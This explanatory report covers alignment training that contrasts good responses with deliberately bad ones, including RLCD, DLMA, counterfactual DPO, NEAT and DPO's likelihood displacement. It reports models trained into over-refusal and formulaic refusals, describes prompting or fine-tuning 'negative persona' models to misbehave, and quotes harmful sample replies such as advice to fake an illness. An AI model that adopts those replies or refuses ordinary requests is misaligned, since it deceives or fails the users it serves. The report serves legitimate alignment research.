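# Training on contrasting and misaligned examples to align language models with less human preference data

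## How preference training works and why it needs human labels

Preference training methods change how a language model behaves by using comparisons between better and worse answers. Developers use them for alignment, which means making a model act as its designers intend: helping with requests, telling the truth and avoiding harm. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make the comparisons. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT. Human comparisons take time and money, so researchers have also tried to get the contrast from deliberately bad examples, such as answers from a model instructed to be harmful.

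In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) imagines a user panicking about a presentation the next day and compares a warm reply with a curt one. A reply worse than the curt one is more useful for studying misalignment, so in this report's version, the good answer suggests one practice run and an early night, and the bad answer tells the user to phone in sick with an invented illness.

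### From text prediction to an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a huge collection of text, and at each point the training raises the probability of the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The result is a base model. This training favours imitating whatever the text contains, including insults and falsehoods, which is why Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, calls the prediction objective itself misaligned. A base model also does not reliably answer prompts. In Lambert's example, a model given a question about the capital of France continues with a question about the capital of Germany. Given the presentation prompt, a base model might well produce a second anxious post.

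Many developers now add midtraining, a shorter training stage on selected documents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its typical size as 100 to 500 billion tokens, with extra weight on mathematics and code, and describes it as preparation for reinforcement learning.

Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, used about 13,000 prompts for this step, starting from the base model GPT-3. After SFT, the model's response to the nervous speaker has the form of a reply. Reinforcement learning depends on this step because it can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model whose search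 queries were so malformed that every attempt failed the format check, which left the reward flat. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, the model produced its first attempts worth grading.

SFT raises the probability of the good answer but gives the model no information about the invented illness. Comparisons provide that information. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. One ranking of nine answers gives 36 preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. "Chosen" means only that the response was preferred to the other one. As Lambert points out, both answers in a pair can be wrong, and the label still gives information about which is less wrong.

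### The reward model

Reinforcement learning samples far more answers than people could read. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to text, ran two million training episodes. So developers train a substitute for the labelers: a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical formula for paired contests:

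P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r is the score, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores the practice-run answer 1.5 and the sick-call answer −0.5. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the practice run is sigmoid(2), or about 0.88. Adding ten points to both scores would not change this probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

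The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the labeler chose the practice run. If the labeler clicked the wrong button, the loss is 2.13, and the gradient moves the two scores in the wrong direction, about seven times as strongly as the correct label would move them in the right direction. When a reward model is confident, the labels that contradict it therefore change it the most, whether they correct the model or are the labeler's mistakes.

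### What reinforcement learning maximises

In the last step the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model's parameters towards the answers with higher scores. The objective has two terms:

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The expected reward is the average score of the answers that the model samples. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. One can estimate it by sampling answers from the model in training and averaging each answer's log-probability under that model minus its log-probability under the starting model (normally the SFT model). The coefficient β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the starting model.

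Korbak explains that without the KL term, the best policy (the model's distribution over answers) would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Every nervous speaker would get the same reply, even if the reward model were perfect. In practice, training on reward alone has produced repetitive and less fluent text in translation, summarisation and dialogue. With the KL term, the best policy is the starting distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Bad answers therefore become rarer but don't disappear. If the starting model gave the practice run and the sick call equally often, a score difference of 2 would make the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer about 7 to 1 at β = 1 and about 55 to 1 at β = 0.5.

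The term also limits the damage from errors in the reward model, which was trained only on certain kinds of answers and can give high scores to odd text outside that range. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of earlier abilities closely tracked the KL distance from the starting model (R² = 0.96) across several kinds of fine-tuning. Penalizing that distance should therefore help preserve those abilities, though it doesn't guarantee it.

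This recipe dates from 2022, and developers have since built on it. Some skip the reward model and train directly on preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). Many now do most of their reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, and *What Broke & Why* reports that they often omit preference tuning in that work. But no program can check whether a reply to a panicking speaker is kind and honest, so a person or another model still has to judge such replies. Lambert notes that the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is not public.

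### Why human labels are slow, noisy and hard to renew

Buying preference comparisons takes advance scheduling. Lambert describes contracts in which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer uses the early batches largely for calibration and discards a larger share of them than of later ones. Buyers have to book specialist labelers for mathematics or code weeks ahead. The data become outdated if the training team is not ready to use them when they arrive.

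Label quality is also a problem. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, but they agreed with one another just 72.6% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common causes of bad labels, such as fatigue, a preference for long answers or for fluent but false ones, and standards that drift over weeks. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates label noise in three public preference datasets at 3.58% for HelpSteer, 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP. The last figure is hard to take at face value, since labels with 50% random error would contain no information for training a reward model. It is safer to conclude that label noise differs enormously between datasets.

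Some disagreements reflect different preferences rather than errors. One reader wants the warm reply and another finds it too long, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that discarding such differences erases real variety in human values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest that some annotators may have no stable view and make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Their evidence comes from ratings, not pairwise choices, and they acknowledge that people probably do hold stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. The invented illness is an easy case, but a large share of ordinary preference data is closer to a choice between two decent replies that differ a little in warmth, which is much harder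 to judge.

Even good preference labels become less useful as the model changes. The reward model learns from answers that the SFT model wrote, but reinforcement learning keeps changing how the model writes. After enough training, the reward model is scoring a kind of text that no labeler has compared. The usual remedy, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is to collect new labels after some training and fit the reward model again. Meta did this weekly for *Llama 2* (2023). Switching to a new base model causes the same problem, because models phrase things differently and the old labels are for the previous model's answers.

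*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes repeatedly training chat models in production, illustrates this decay. On later, unseen batches, its reward models picked the preferred answer only about 55–60% of the time for static chats and 50–55% for interactive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on a batch rose once that batch was added to the training data. Users and annotators may also have changed between batches, so the drop cannot be attributed to changes in the chat model alone.

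How many new labels a project needs during training is less settled than the standard remedy suggests. In the 2019 experiments, labels collected during training mattered for summarisation but made no important difference to simple changes of style. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the old pairs to match what the current model writes, instead of collecting new ones, and reports clear gains over baseline methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current model's answers because repeated collection is "often intractable for human annotators". Both methods make further use of existing labels, so they still need a first set.

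### Three uses of a bad example

Deliberately bad answers reduce the need for human labels in a different way, because whoever made them already knows they are bad. Developers can use the sick-call reply in three ways, which have different effects on the model.

A deliberately bad reply can serve as the rejected half of a pair, with a good reply as the chosen half. This is contrastive training in the strict sense, because the loss depends on the difference between the two. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested when learning "what not to do" works better than plain imitation. Models that learned from comparisons did much better than imitators on ranked data, such as summaries of varying quality. The advantage mostly disappeared when the data had only two grades, such as code that passes or fails its tests. This is a reason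 to expect less from pairs of good and deliberately bad replies, which look rather like two-grade data.

A model can also be trained on the sick-call reply alone, to make that reply less likely. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), for instance, uses single answers labeled with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Reinforcement learning similarly lowers the probability of a sampled answer that scores below the average. But lowering an answer's probability does not specify what should replace it. Probability taken from the invented illness could move to the practice run or to an invented funeral.

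Finally, the model can learn to imitate the bad reply under a marker or beside an explanation. Training raises the probability of the sick-call text, but only in a context that identifies it as bad. When the model is used, the developer supplies the marker for good text. Korbak tried a version of this in pretraining, conditioning text on alignment scores, and found that it gave better alignment and more resistance to adversarial prompts than the other pretraining objectives he compared. The risk is that the model will leak the bad behaviour it has practised into contexts that don't call for it.

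### The two questions

Whether any of this is worth doing comes down to two questions, and loose wording makes both too easy to answer.

An evaluation should test whether the method improves alignment over a named baseline without lowering scores on named task benchmarks. The baseline should be the same model trained for the same amount on good answers alone, so that any gain can be credited to the contrast. The benchmarks need to be named because preference training can lower scores on particular tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but that RLHF lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and French-to-English translation, a loss known as the alignment tax. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced these drops. Comparing InstructGPT with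 GPT-3 tests a whole training pipeline against a raw base model, so it doesn't show how much the rejected answers contributed.

A method counts as front-loading if, applied before anyone collects human preference data, it reduces the amount of those data needed for a given result or leaves a benefit that survives later training. A good alignment score straight after pretraining is not enough to show this, because later training might have reached the same score anyway or might erase the gain. In a suitable test, Askell and colleagues first trained a preference model (their term for a reward model) on public signals of approval from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned it on 500 or 5,000 task-specific pairs and compared it with a model that had skipped the first step. For large models, the early training gave clearly better accuracy from the same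 number of pairs. This result is for the model that judges answers, and any reduction in the data needed to train the assistant that writes them would have to be measured separately.

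## Making preference pairs from contrasting prompts

A developer can get a bad answer by asking a model for one. For example, the developer can send the nervous speaker's message twice, asking for a harmless reply the first time and a harmful one the second. The model may then suggest a practice run in the first reply and calling in sick in the second. Nobody has to compare the replies, because the developer knows which request produced each one. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) built a complete training method on this idea and compared it with training on the good answers alone. Their results give a first indication of what the bad answers add.

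### How RLCD builds a pair

RLCD, short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, starts with a base model and conversations that end where the assistant should reply. It turns each conversation into a positive prompt and a negative prompt. For harmlessness, the two differ in a short description in parentheses just before the reply, such as "harmless, helpful response" in the positive prompt and "harmful, unhelpful response" in the negative one. A base model is more likely to write a harmful reply when the description labels it as harmful. Yang and colleagues wrote 16 such pairs of descriptions and picked one at random for each conversation. To sharpen the contrast, they attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier replies.

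The base model then answers both prompts. The method labels the answer to the positive prompt as chosen and the other as rejected, regardless of what the answers contain. Training then follows the usual RLHF recipe, with a reward model fine-tuned from the same base model.

People still write the descriptions, and the harmlessness and helpfulness conversations came from datasets that Anthropic had collected for RLHF. But nobody labels which response in a pair is better. Yang and colleagues also tuned the training length and the KL coefficient without human preference data, using the average score from RLCD's own reward model.

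Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the wanted attribute, and the two prompts should otherwise look as similar as possible, so that the answers don't differ in irrelevant ways. In practice, they advise focusing more on similarity, because the method amplifies small hints. When early versions of the prompts mentioned politeness, the model soon learned to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry" because this raised its reward, so they removed many of those mentions.

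### RLAIF and context distillation

RLCD uses ideas from two older methods. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model writes two answers to the same unaltered prompt, and a language model judges them. The judge receives the conversation, an instruction such as "choose the response that is less harmful", and the two answers as options A and B. The label comes from the probabilities the judge assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text, so a pair might get a soft label of 0.58 to 0.42 instead of a single winner.

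RLAIF compares two answers to the same prompt, which are often about equally good or bad. Yang and colleagues show a conversation in which a user wants to ruin someone's reputation with a false accusation. Both RLAIF answers helped with the smear, one by suggesting a tweet and the other by suggesting a vaguer insult. The judge, LLaMA-7B, still gave one of them a score of 0.577, a stronger preference than for more than half of all pairs. For the same conversation, the answer from RLCD's positive prompt warned that the claim was probably false and could do serious damage, while the answer from its negative prompt encouraged the user to go ahead.

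Context distillation, which Askell and colleagues used in 2021, keeps only the positive prompt. The model writes an answer with the helpful description in its prompt, then learns by SFT to give that answer without the description. Training includes no rejected answers, so context distillation is close to the right baseline for testing contrastive training. But it also replaces reinforcement learning with imitation, so a gap between RLCD and context distillation could come from either the missing rejected answers or the change in training method.

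### What the raters preferred

Yang and colleagues aligned the base model LLaMA-7B in every experiment. Either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B wrote the preference pairs. The three tasks, with about 40,000 prompts each, were harmless replies to toxic or unethical conversations, helpful replies to ordinary questions, and story outlines. For each comparison between two methods, human raters judged 200 pairs of final answers on an eight-point scale. The two methods' scores add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie.

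| Model writing the pairs | RLCD against | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | RLAIF | 5.62 / 3.38 | 4.64 / 4.36 | 5.88 / 3.12 | 5.97 / 3.03 |
| LLaMA-7B | Context distillation | 4.51 / 4.49 | 4.69 / 4.31 | 5.73 / 3.27 | 5.67 / 3.33 |
| LLaMA-30B | RLAIF | 4.71 / 4.29 | 4.50 / 4.50 | 4.51 / 4.49 | 4.76 / 4.24 |
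| LLaMA-30B | Context distillation | 4.80 / 4.20 | 4.88 / 4.12 | 5.72 / 3.28 | 5.78 / 3.22 |

With pairs from the 7B model, RLCD clearly beats RLAIF on harmlessness but ties with context distillation. Human raters therefore saw no benefit from the deliberately harmful answers, even though such answers should be most instructive for harmlessness. With pairs from the 30B model, RLCD gains a small lead over context distillation on harmlessness, and most of its lead over RLAIF disappears.

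GPT-4 also judged 1,000 examples per comparison, and its preferences sometimes differed from the human ratings. With 7B pairs, it preferred RLCD to context distillation on harmlessness in 69.7% of cases, while the human scores were level. With 30B pairs, it preferred RLAIF to RLCD on story outlines in 64.1% of cases, while the human raters slightly favored RLCD. On the examples that both judged, the agreement rate between GPT-4 and the human raters was mostly between 60% and 80%, which is too low to settle the close comparisons.

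RLCD's large wins on helpfulness may partly reflect the length of its answers. With 7B pairs, its answers to the helpfulness prompts averaged 118 tokens, against about 35 for both RLAIF and context distillation. With 30B pairs, RLAIF's answers grew to about 85 tokens and it no longer trailed RLCD, while context distillation's stayed at about 38 tokens and it still trailed far behind. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer answers may satisfy the helpfulness criterion better, and a fuller answer to a question such as what Thomas Edison invented is better than "The light bulb." But the results would look much the same if raters simply liked longer answers.

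None of these evaluations measures task accuracy. The helpfulness scores reflect raters' opinions of a reply, so a confident wrong answer can score well. RLCD's appendices add measurements of fluency, variety of wording, length and scores from a separate reward model, but no benchmark with correct answers. On the harmlessness prompts, training with pairs from the 7B model made the wording less varied. Distinct words made up 11% of a sample of RLCD's output, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model, because the trained model often refused in the same words.

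### Label noise and better judges

A small calculation shows why RLCD's lead over RLAIF should depend on the quality of the judge. Suppose answer quality is a single number, normally distributed with standard deviation 1. If the positive prompt raises average quality by 2 relative to the negative prompt, the difference in quality between the two answers has mean 2 and standard deviation 1.414 (the square root of 2). RLCD's label is right when that difference is above zero, about 92% of the time.

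In RLAIF, both answers come from the same prompt, so their difference has mean 0 and the judge has to detect which way it went. If the judge perceives the difference with added noise of standard deviation s, then

P(correct label) = 1/2 + arctan(1.414/s)/π

The judge is right about 70% of the time with s = 2 and about 93% with s = 0.3. The two methods are equally accurate at s ≈ 0.36. As the judge improves, RLAIF's accuracy approaches 100%, while RLCD's stays at 92% unless someone finds prompts that produce answers that differ more. Such pairs are easier to tell apart, so the reward model may learn less from them. In this example, the average gap between two answers to one prompt is only 1.13, so a good judge correctly labels pairs that differ less than RLCD's do.

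RLCD's real prompts were much weaker than the ones in the example. Yang and colleagues checked RLCD's labels against a reward model trained on human preference data. For pairs generated by a 7B model, agreement was 54% for harmlessness and 68% for helpfulness. For pairs generated by a 30B model, it was 60% and 74%. Taken at face value, these figures correspond to quality shifts of about 0.1 to 0.9, compared with 2 in the example. The labels were probably somewhat more accurate than this, because the reward model makes mistakes too, which tend to pull agreement towards 50%.

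RLAIF's labels agreed with the same reward model less often in every case, and on harmlessness they agreed only 44% of the time with the 7B judge and 46% with the 30B judge. Random noise alone cannot push agreement below 50%, so these judges were probably biased as well. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may pick the worse one because the question contains the word "harmful". Another of their explanations is that several scoring instructions also asked for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

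The best evidence that labeling was the problem comes from a variant in which Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's pairs but had the RLAIF judge relabel them. With pairs generated by a 7B model, GPT-4 preferred outputs from the model trained on the original labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. With pairs from a 30B model, the figure was 54.6%, and the relabeled version won 63.6% of the time on story outlines. LLaMA-7B was evidently better at producing a contrast than at recognising one, and much of that difference was gone at 30B.

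Giving the 30B judge a few worked examples helped RLAIF further. The resulting reward model matched human harmlessness labels 57% of the time, up from 45.7% and slightly above RLCD's 55.9%. GPT-4 then rated RLAIF's answers as more harmless than RLCD's by 57.9% to 42.1%, but it also rated them as less helpful, and many of them repeated the same apologetic formula. When asked for a deep-dish pizza recipe, for example, the assistant said only that it knew how to make one.

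The calculation doesn't explain everything. At 30B, RLCD's labels were still more accurate than RLAIF's, by 14 percentage points on harmlessness and 8 on helpfulness, yet human raters saw little difference between the trained models. Correct labels may be more useful when the two answers are close, or 200 ratings may be too few to detect the remaining difference. Either way, a developer with a much stronger judge than LLaMA-30B has less reason to label answers by the prompts that produced them, and more reason to use contrasting prompts to produce varied answers for that judge to label.

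### Scoring a pair with the prompts that produced it

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, kept the contrasting prompts and added a check on each pair that needs no judge. Their method, DLMA, measures how much likelier each answer is under the positive prompt than under the negative one. For a question q with answers a₁ (from the positive prompt p₊) and a₂ (from the negative prompt p₋), the score is

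R = log[π(a₁ | p₊, q) / π(a₁ | p₋, q)] − log[π(a₂ | p₊, q) / π(a₂ | p₋, q)]

where π is the probability that the model gives to the answer. Suppose the practice-run reply is 55 times likelier under the positive prompt and the sick-call reply is 20 times likelier under the negative prompt. The two logarithms are about 4 and −3, so R is about 7. A score near zero means that the prompts hardly affected what the model would write, and the label deserves little trust. Liu and colleagues train with DPO and use R, within limits, to set how large a margin the training should aim for between the two answers.

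On pairs that Llama2-7B wrote under the contrasting prompts, the sign of the score R agreed with human annotators 79.4% of the time. Asking a model directly which answer was better gave lower agreement, 56.8% for Llama2-7B and 66.2% for Llama2-70B. But on an existing preference dataset, whose answers came from other sources, the score from Llama2-7B agreed with the human labels only 51% of the time, which is about chance.

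A plausible reason for this gap is that an answer is usually more likely under the prompt that produced it than under the other prompt. The average of R over pairs sampled this way equals the sum of the two KL divergences between the model's answer distributions under the two prompts, which is never negative, even if the prompts change only the tone. A positive R therefore partly reflects which prompt produced which answer, information that RLCD already uses. DLMA mainly adds the size of the score. On one safety dataset, GPT-4 preferred the answer from the positive prompt in 35% of pairs when R was between 0 and 10, and in 80% when R was above 30.

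The results fit this reading. With GPT-4 as the judge on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the 7B model trained with DLMA beat the one trained with RLCD in 43% of cases and lost in 25%. It beat a version trained without the score by 30% to 17%, with more than half of the comparisons tied. Performance dropped most when both answers were written to the same prompt instead of contrasting ones. That version lost to full DLMA by 53% to 24%.

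Liu and colleagues also trained the same model on the human preference data in PKU-SafeRLHF. DLMA beat DPO trained on those data by 45% to 34% and RLHF by 40% to 38%. The second result is practically a tie, which is still good for a method that uses no human-labeled pairs. These results are for a 7B model, one safety dataset and GPT-4 as the judge.

Liu and colleagues also tested context distillation, scoring answers with a public model that measures harmfulness (lower is better). On PKU-SafeRLHF, the starting 7B model scored 6.28, RLAIF 6.12, context distillation 3.58, RLCD 3.32 and DLMA 1.92. Imitating the good answers again gave most of RLCD's improvement. DLMA's lower score is more encouraging evidence for using rejected answers, but DLMA also changed the training algorithm, and in their tests DPO did better than reinforcement learning on the same kind of pairs.

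### Contrasting with the ordinary answer

Butcher (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO*, also made pairs in which one answer is the model's ordinary answer, given without any added instruction. The encouraging variant uses the answer to a positive prompt as the chosen response and the ordinary answer as the rejected one. The discouraging variant uses the ordinary answer as the chosen response and the answer to a negative prompt as the rejected one. A "contrastive" variant pairs the answers to the positive and negative prompts, as RLCD does. All of them train with DPO as though both answers had come from the plain prompt, which changes the model's default behaviour.

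The discouraging variant is useful when good behaviour is hard to request but its opposite is easy to request. Telling a model not to invent facts may have very little effect, but it can easily follow an instruction to add information that is not in the source. Similarly, a developer who can't describe a perfectly unbiased answer can still ask for a biased one.

Butcher's experiments are small, with 1,000 samples per test on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. They are useful here because they compare the method with SFT on the good answers and also measure accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark. In the bias test, the original model scored 61.7% on BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers. SFT on the good answers lowered this to 57.5%, while the discouraging variant raised it to 66.9% and the contrastive variant to 66.7%. The HellaSwag score was 81.8%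 before training, 84.2% after training with the discouraging variant, and 82.0% after training with the contrastive variant.

The encouraging variant's BBQ score fell to 59.4%, and its HellaSwag score fell 20 points to 61.4%. Butcher attributes this to the model's inability to properly follow the instruction to be unbiased, fair and positive, which meant its "good" answers were not good. The second task, sticking to the supplied text, had a more concrete request, and every variant stayed within half a point of the original HellaSwag score. The contrastive variant raised the rate of factually consistent answers on this task from 92.4% to 96.0%, while SFT left it at 92.1%.

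In both tests, training on the pairs improved behaviour more than training on the good answers alone, and the better variants kept accuracy on one benchmark. Among this group of methods, this is the most direct evidence for answering yes to the first question, but it comes from one small model and one benchmark. The model had also already been tuned to follow instructions, so we don't know what a base model would do.

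Butcher also tried to make a model ignore an instruction. Training had taught the model to leave names out of news summaries, which cut the average from 4.37 names to 0.20, but a user who asked for full names could bring it back up to 1.78. Butcher then added that request to the recorded prompt in the preference pairs, with the ordinary answer as chosen and the answer that followed the request as rejected. After training on these pairs, the same request produced 0.32 names on average.

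Negative-prompt alignment (NEAT) adds deliberately bad answers to training that already uses human data. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative-Prompt-Driven Alignment for Generative Language Model*, started with about 112,000 human-labeled training pairs from HH-RLHF and an existing reward model. They argue that such data contain too few truly bad answers, since the reward model's scores differed by more than one point in only about a quarter of the pairs. During training, NEAT therefore prompts the model to act as a "helpless and harmful chatbot", scores the result and adds it to the list of answers to the same question. It trains the model to imitate the best answer on the list and favor higher-scoring answers over lower-scoring ones, and it explicitly lowers the probability of the worst answer.

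On Llama-3-8B, NEAT reached an average reward of −3.43, compared with −4.05 for DPO and −3.91 for a similar ranking method without the prompted answers. Adding answers from a positive prompt raised NEAT's reward to −2.56, a larger gain than the negative prompt gave. These scores come from a reward model, and NEAT trains on reward-model scores, so they mostly confirm that the optimisation worked. As an outside check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged a set of 30 answers, and NEAT beat DPO 20 times and lost 6 times. NEAT starts with human pairs and a reward model, so it may get more out of human preference data, but it does not align a model before those data exist.

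### Later uses, and models trained to misbehave

More recent work focuses on the chosen answer rather than the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and less on that of the rejected ones. This agrees with NEAT's larger gain from the positive prompt and with Butcher's failure when the "good" answers were poor. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (July 2026) describes a production example that uses only a positive prompt. For safety training, a system prompt makes the model write a refusal, which becomes the chosen answer. No negative prompt is needed because the model's normal response to an unsafe request is bad enough to reject.

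*Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) uses contrasting answers to adjust a model while it runs, without training on them. Its method, AlignEZ, asks a base model to describe how a helpful agent and a harmful agent would each handle a question, and then to answer in both roles. It finds the directions in which the model's activations differ between the two sets of answers, and adjusts the activations along those directions. Across four base models and four kinds of task, the adjusted model's answers won more often than they lost against the unadjusted model's in 87.5% of cases, with an average margin of 7.2 percentage points. The pairs evidently contain useful information even when they come from a model with no instruction training, though the margin is modest.

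A developer could also fine-tune a separate model into a "negative persona", an assistant that misbehaves by default, and use its answers as the rejected ones. RLCD, DLMA, counterfactual DPO and NEAT all get their bad answers by prompting, so their results don't show whether a trained persona would work better. It should at least misbehave more reliably than a base model prompted with only a few words in parentheses. But the developer would need misaligned examples to train it and would have to make sure the resulting model isn't released. Fine-tuning would probably also change the persona's vocabulary and answer length, and the reward model might learn those differences instead of the difference in conduct.

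### When the pairs go wrong

A base model may ignore the description in the prompt. In one of RLCD's sample conversations, a user asks for help vandalising a mailbox. LLaMA-30B's supposedly ethical reply said it could help in lots of ways but could not give specific advice, while its supposedly unethical reply scolded the user for not knowing right from wrong. RLCD still labels the scolding reply as rejected. In another conversation, about passing off stolen songs as one's own, both of LLaMA-7B's replies more or less gave permission, so the label meant very little.

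Adila and colleagues deal with the second kind of failure by discarding pairs whose answers are too similar in the model's internal representation. That filter would not remove a reversed pair like the one about the mailbox, whose answers are quite different. DLMA's score might catch some reversals, but it comes from the same model that misread the prompt. Butcher's remedy is to find out first which instructions the model can follow, then pair an answer produced under one of them with the ordinary answer. A safety-trained model may fail in the opposite direction by refusing to give the bad answer. Liu and colleagues argue that their method can still work then, because the chosen answer only has to be safer than the rejected one.

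Even when a model follows both prompts, its answers can differ in ways unrelated to alignment. RLCD uses matched descriptions to try to prevent this. DLMA's two system prompts are less closely matched. One mentions strict ethical guidelines and safety protocols, while the other mentions generating any kind of content. If the first makes replies more formal, the model also learns to prefer formality. An overly narrow contrast causes a related problem. When Yang and colleagues removed helpfulness from the harmlessness descriptions, GPT-4 still judged RLCD more harmless than the methods it was compared with, but the trained model often gave replies unrelated to the conversation, since an irrelevant reply is rarely harmful.

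In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, the model's developers first used refusals written by people as the chosen answers. The model assigned this wording a very low probability, and training towards it made the model refuse too often and forget earlier abilities. Refusals that the model wrote itself, under a system prompt, did not have these side effects.

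## How the training objective uses the rejected response

When training uses pairs of good and bad replies, the effect of the bad reply depends on the training loss. RLCD uses its pairs to train a reward model, while DLMA and Butcher's counterfactual method train the language model directly on theirs with DPO. DPO is meant to make the good reply more likely and the bad one less likely. But its loss depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities, which can widen even as both replies become less likely.

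### DPO's loss and its gradient

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy in RLHF. For a prompt x and an answer y, that policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the starting model (the "reference model" in DPO papers) and Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the idea of using this formula in reverse. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, solving it for the reward gives

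r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

So every policy has an implied reward, which is high for the answers that the policy has made more likely than they were under the reference model. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, but it cancels from the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Putting that difference into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

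L = −log sigmoid(β · {log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]})

DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. The original paper reports results similar to or better than those of RLHF with almost no hyperparameter tuning. It does not establish how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar prompts compared with an explicit reward model.

Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

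β · sigmoid(r_rejected − r_chosen) · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

where r is the implied reward. The bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight. The sigmoid in front sets the size of the step. It is 0.5 at the start of training, approaches 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and approaches 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

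Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both replies a log-probability of −20. Before training, the difference in the braces is zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some training, the practice-run reply is at −22 and the sick-call reply at −30. The difference is now 8, and the loss has dropped to −log sigmoid(0.8), or 0.371, even though the practice-run reply has become about 7 times less likely. The loss fell because the sick-call reply became about 22,000 times less likely. The loss would be the same if the sick-call reply had stayed at −20 and the practice-run reply had risen to −12, becoming almost 3,000 times more likely.

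Probabilities sum to one, so other replies must have become more likely, but the loss contains no information about which ones. At the start of training, the two replies had a combined probability of about four in a billion, which is normal for any particular long text. Nearly everything the model writes in use is therefore some other reply, and training changes the probabilities of those replies too.

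### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can happen without most of the causes proposed earlier (limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the preceding SFT stage). They trained on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer whether it agreed. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99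 to 0.03, but it went to harmless variants such as "yes". These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs. The pattern also appeared in base models without any SFT.

Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can also make "Yes" more likely, because of how the tokens' vectors are arranged. The model represents the text so far as a vector and scores each possible next token by how well the token's own vector matches it. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". As a heavily simplified example, suppose the vectors are single numbers on a scale from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training moves the text's vector towards agreement. If the probabilities start at 85% for "No", 10% for "Yes" and 5% for "Never", a step of half a unit changes them to about 52%,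 46% and 2%. The loss measures only the odds of "No" against "Never", which have improved from 17 to 1 to 28 to 1.

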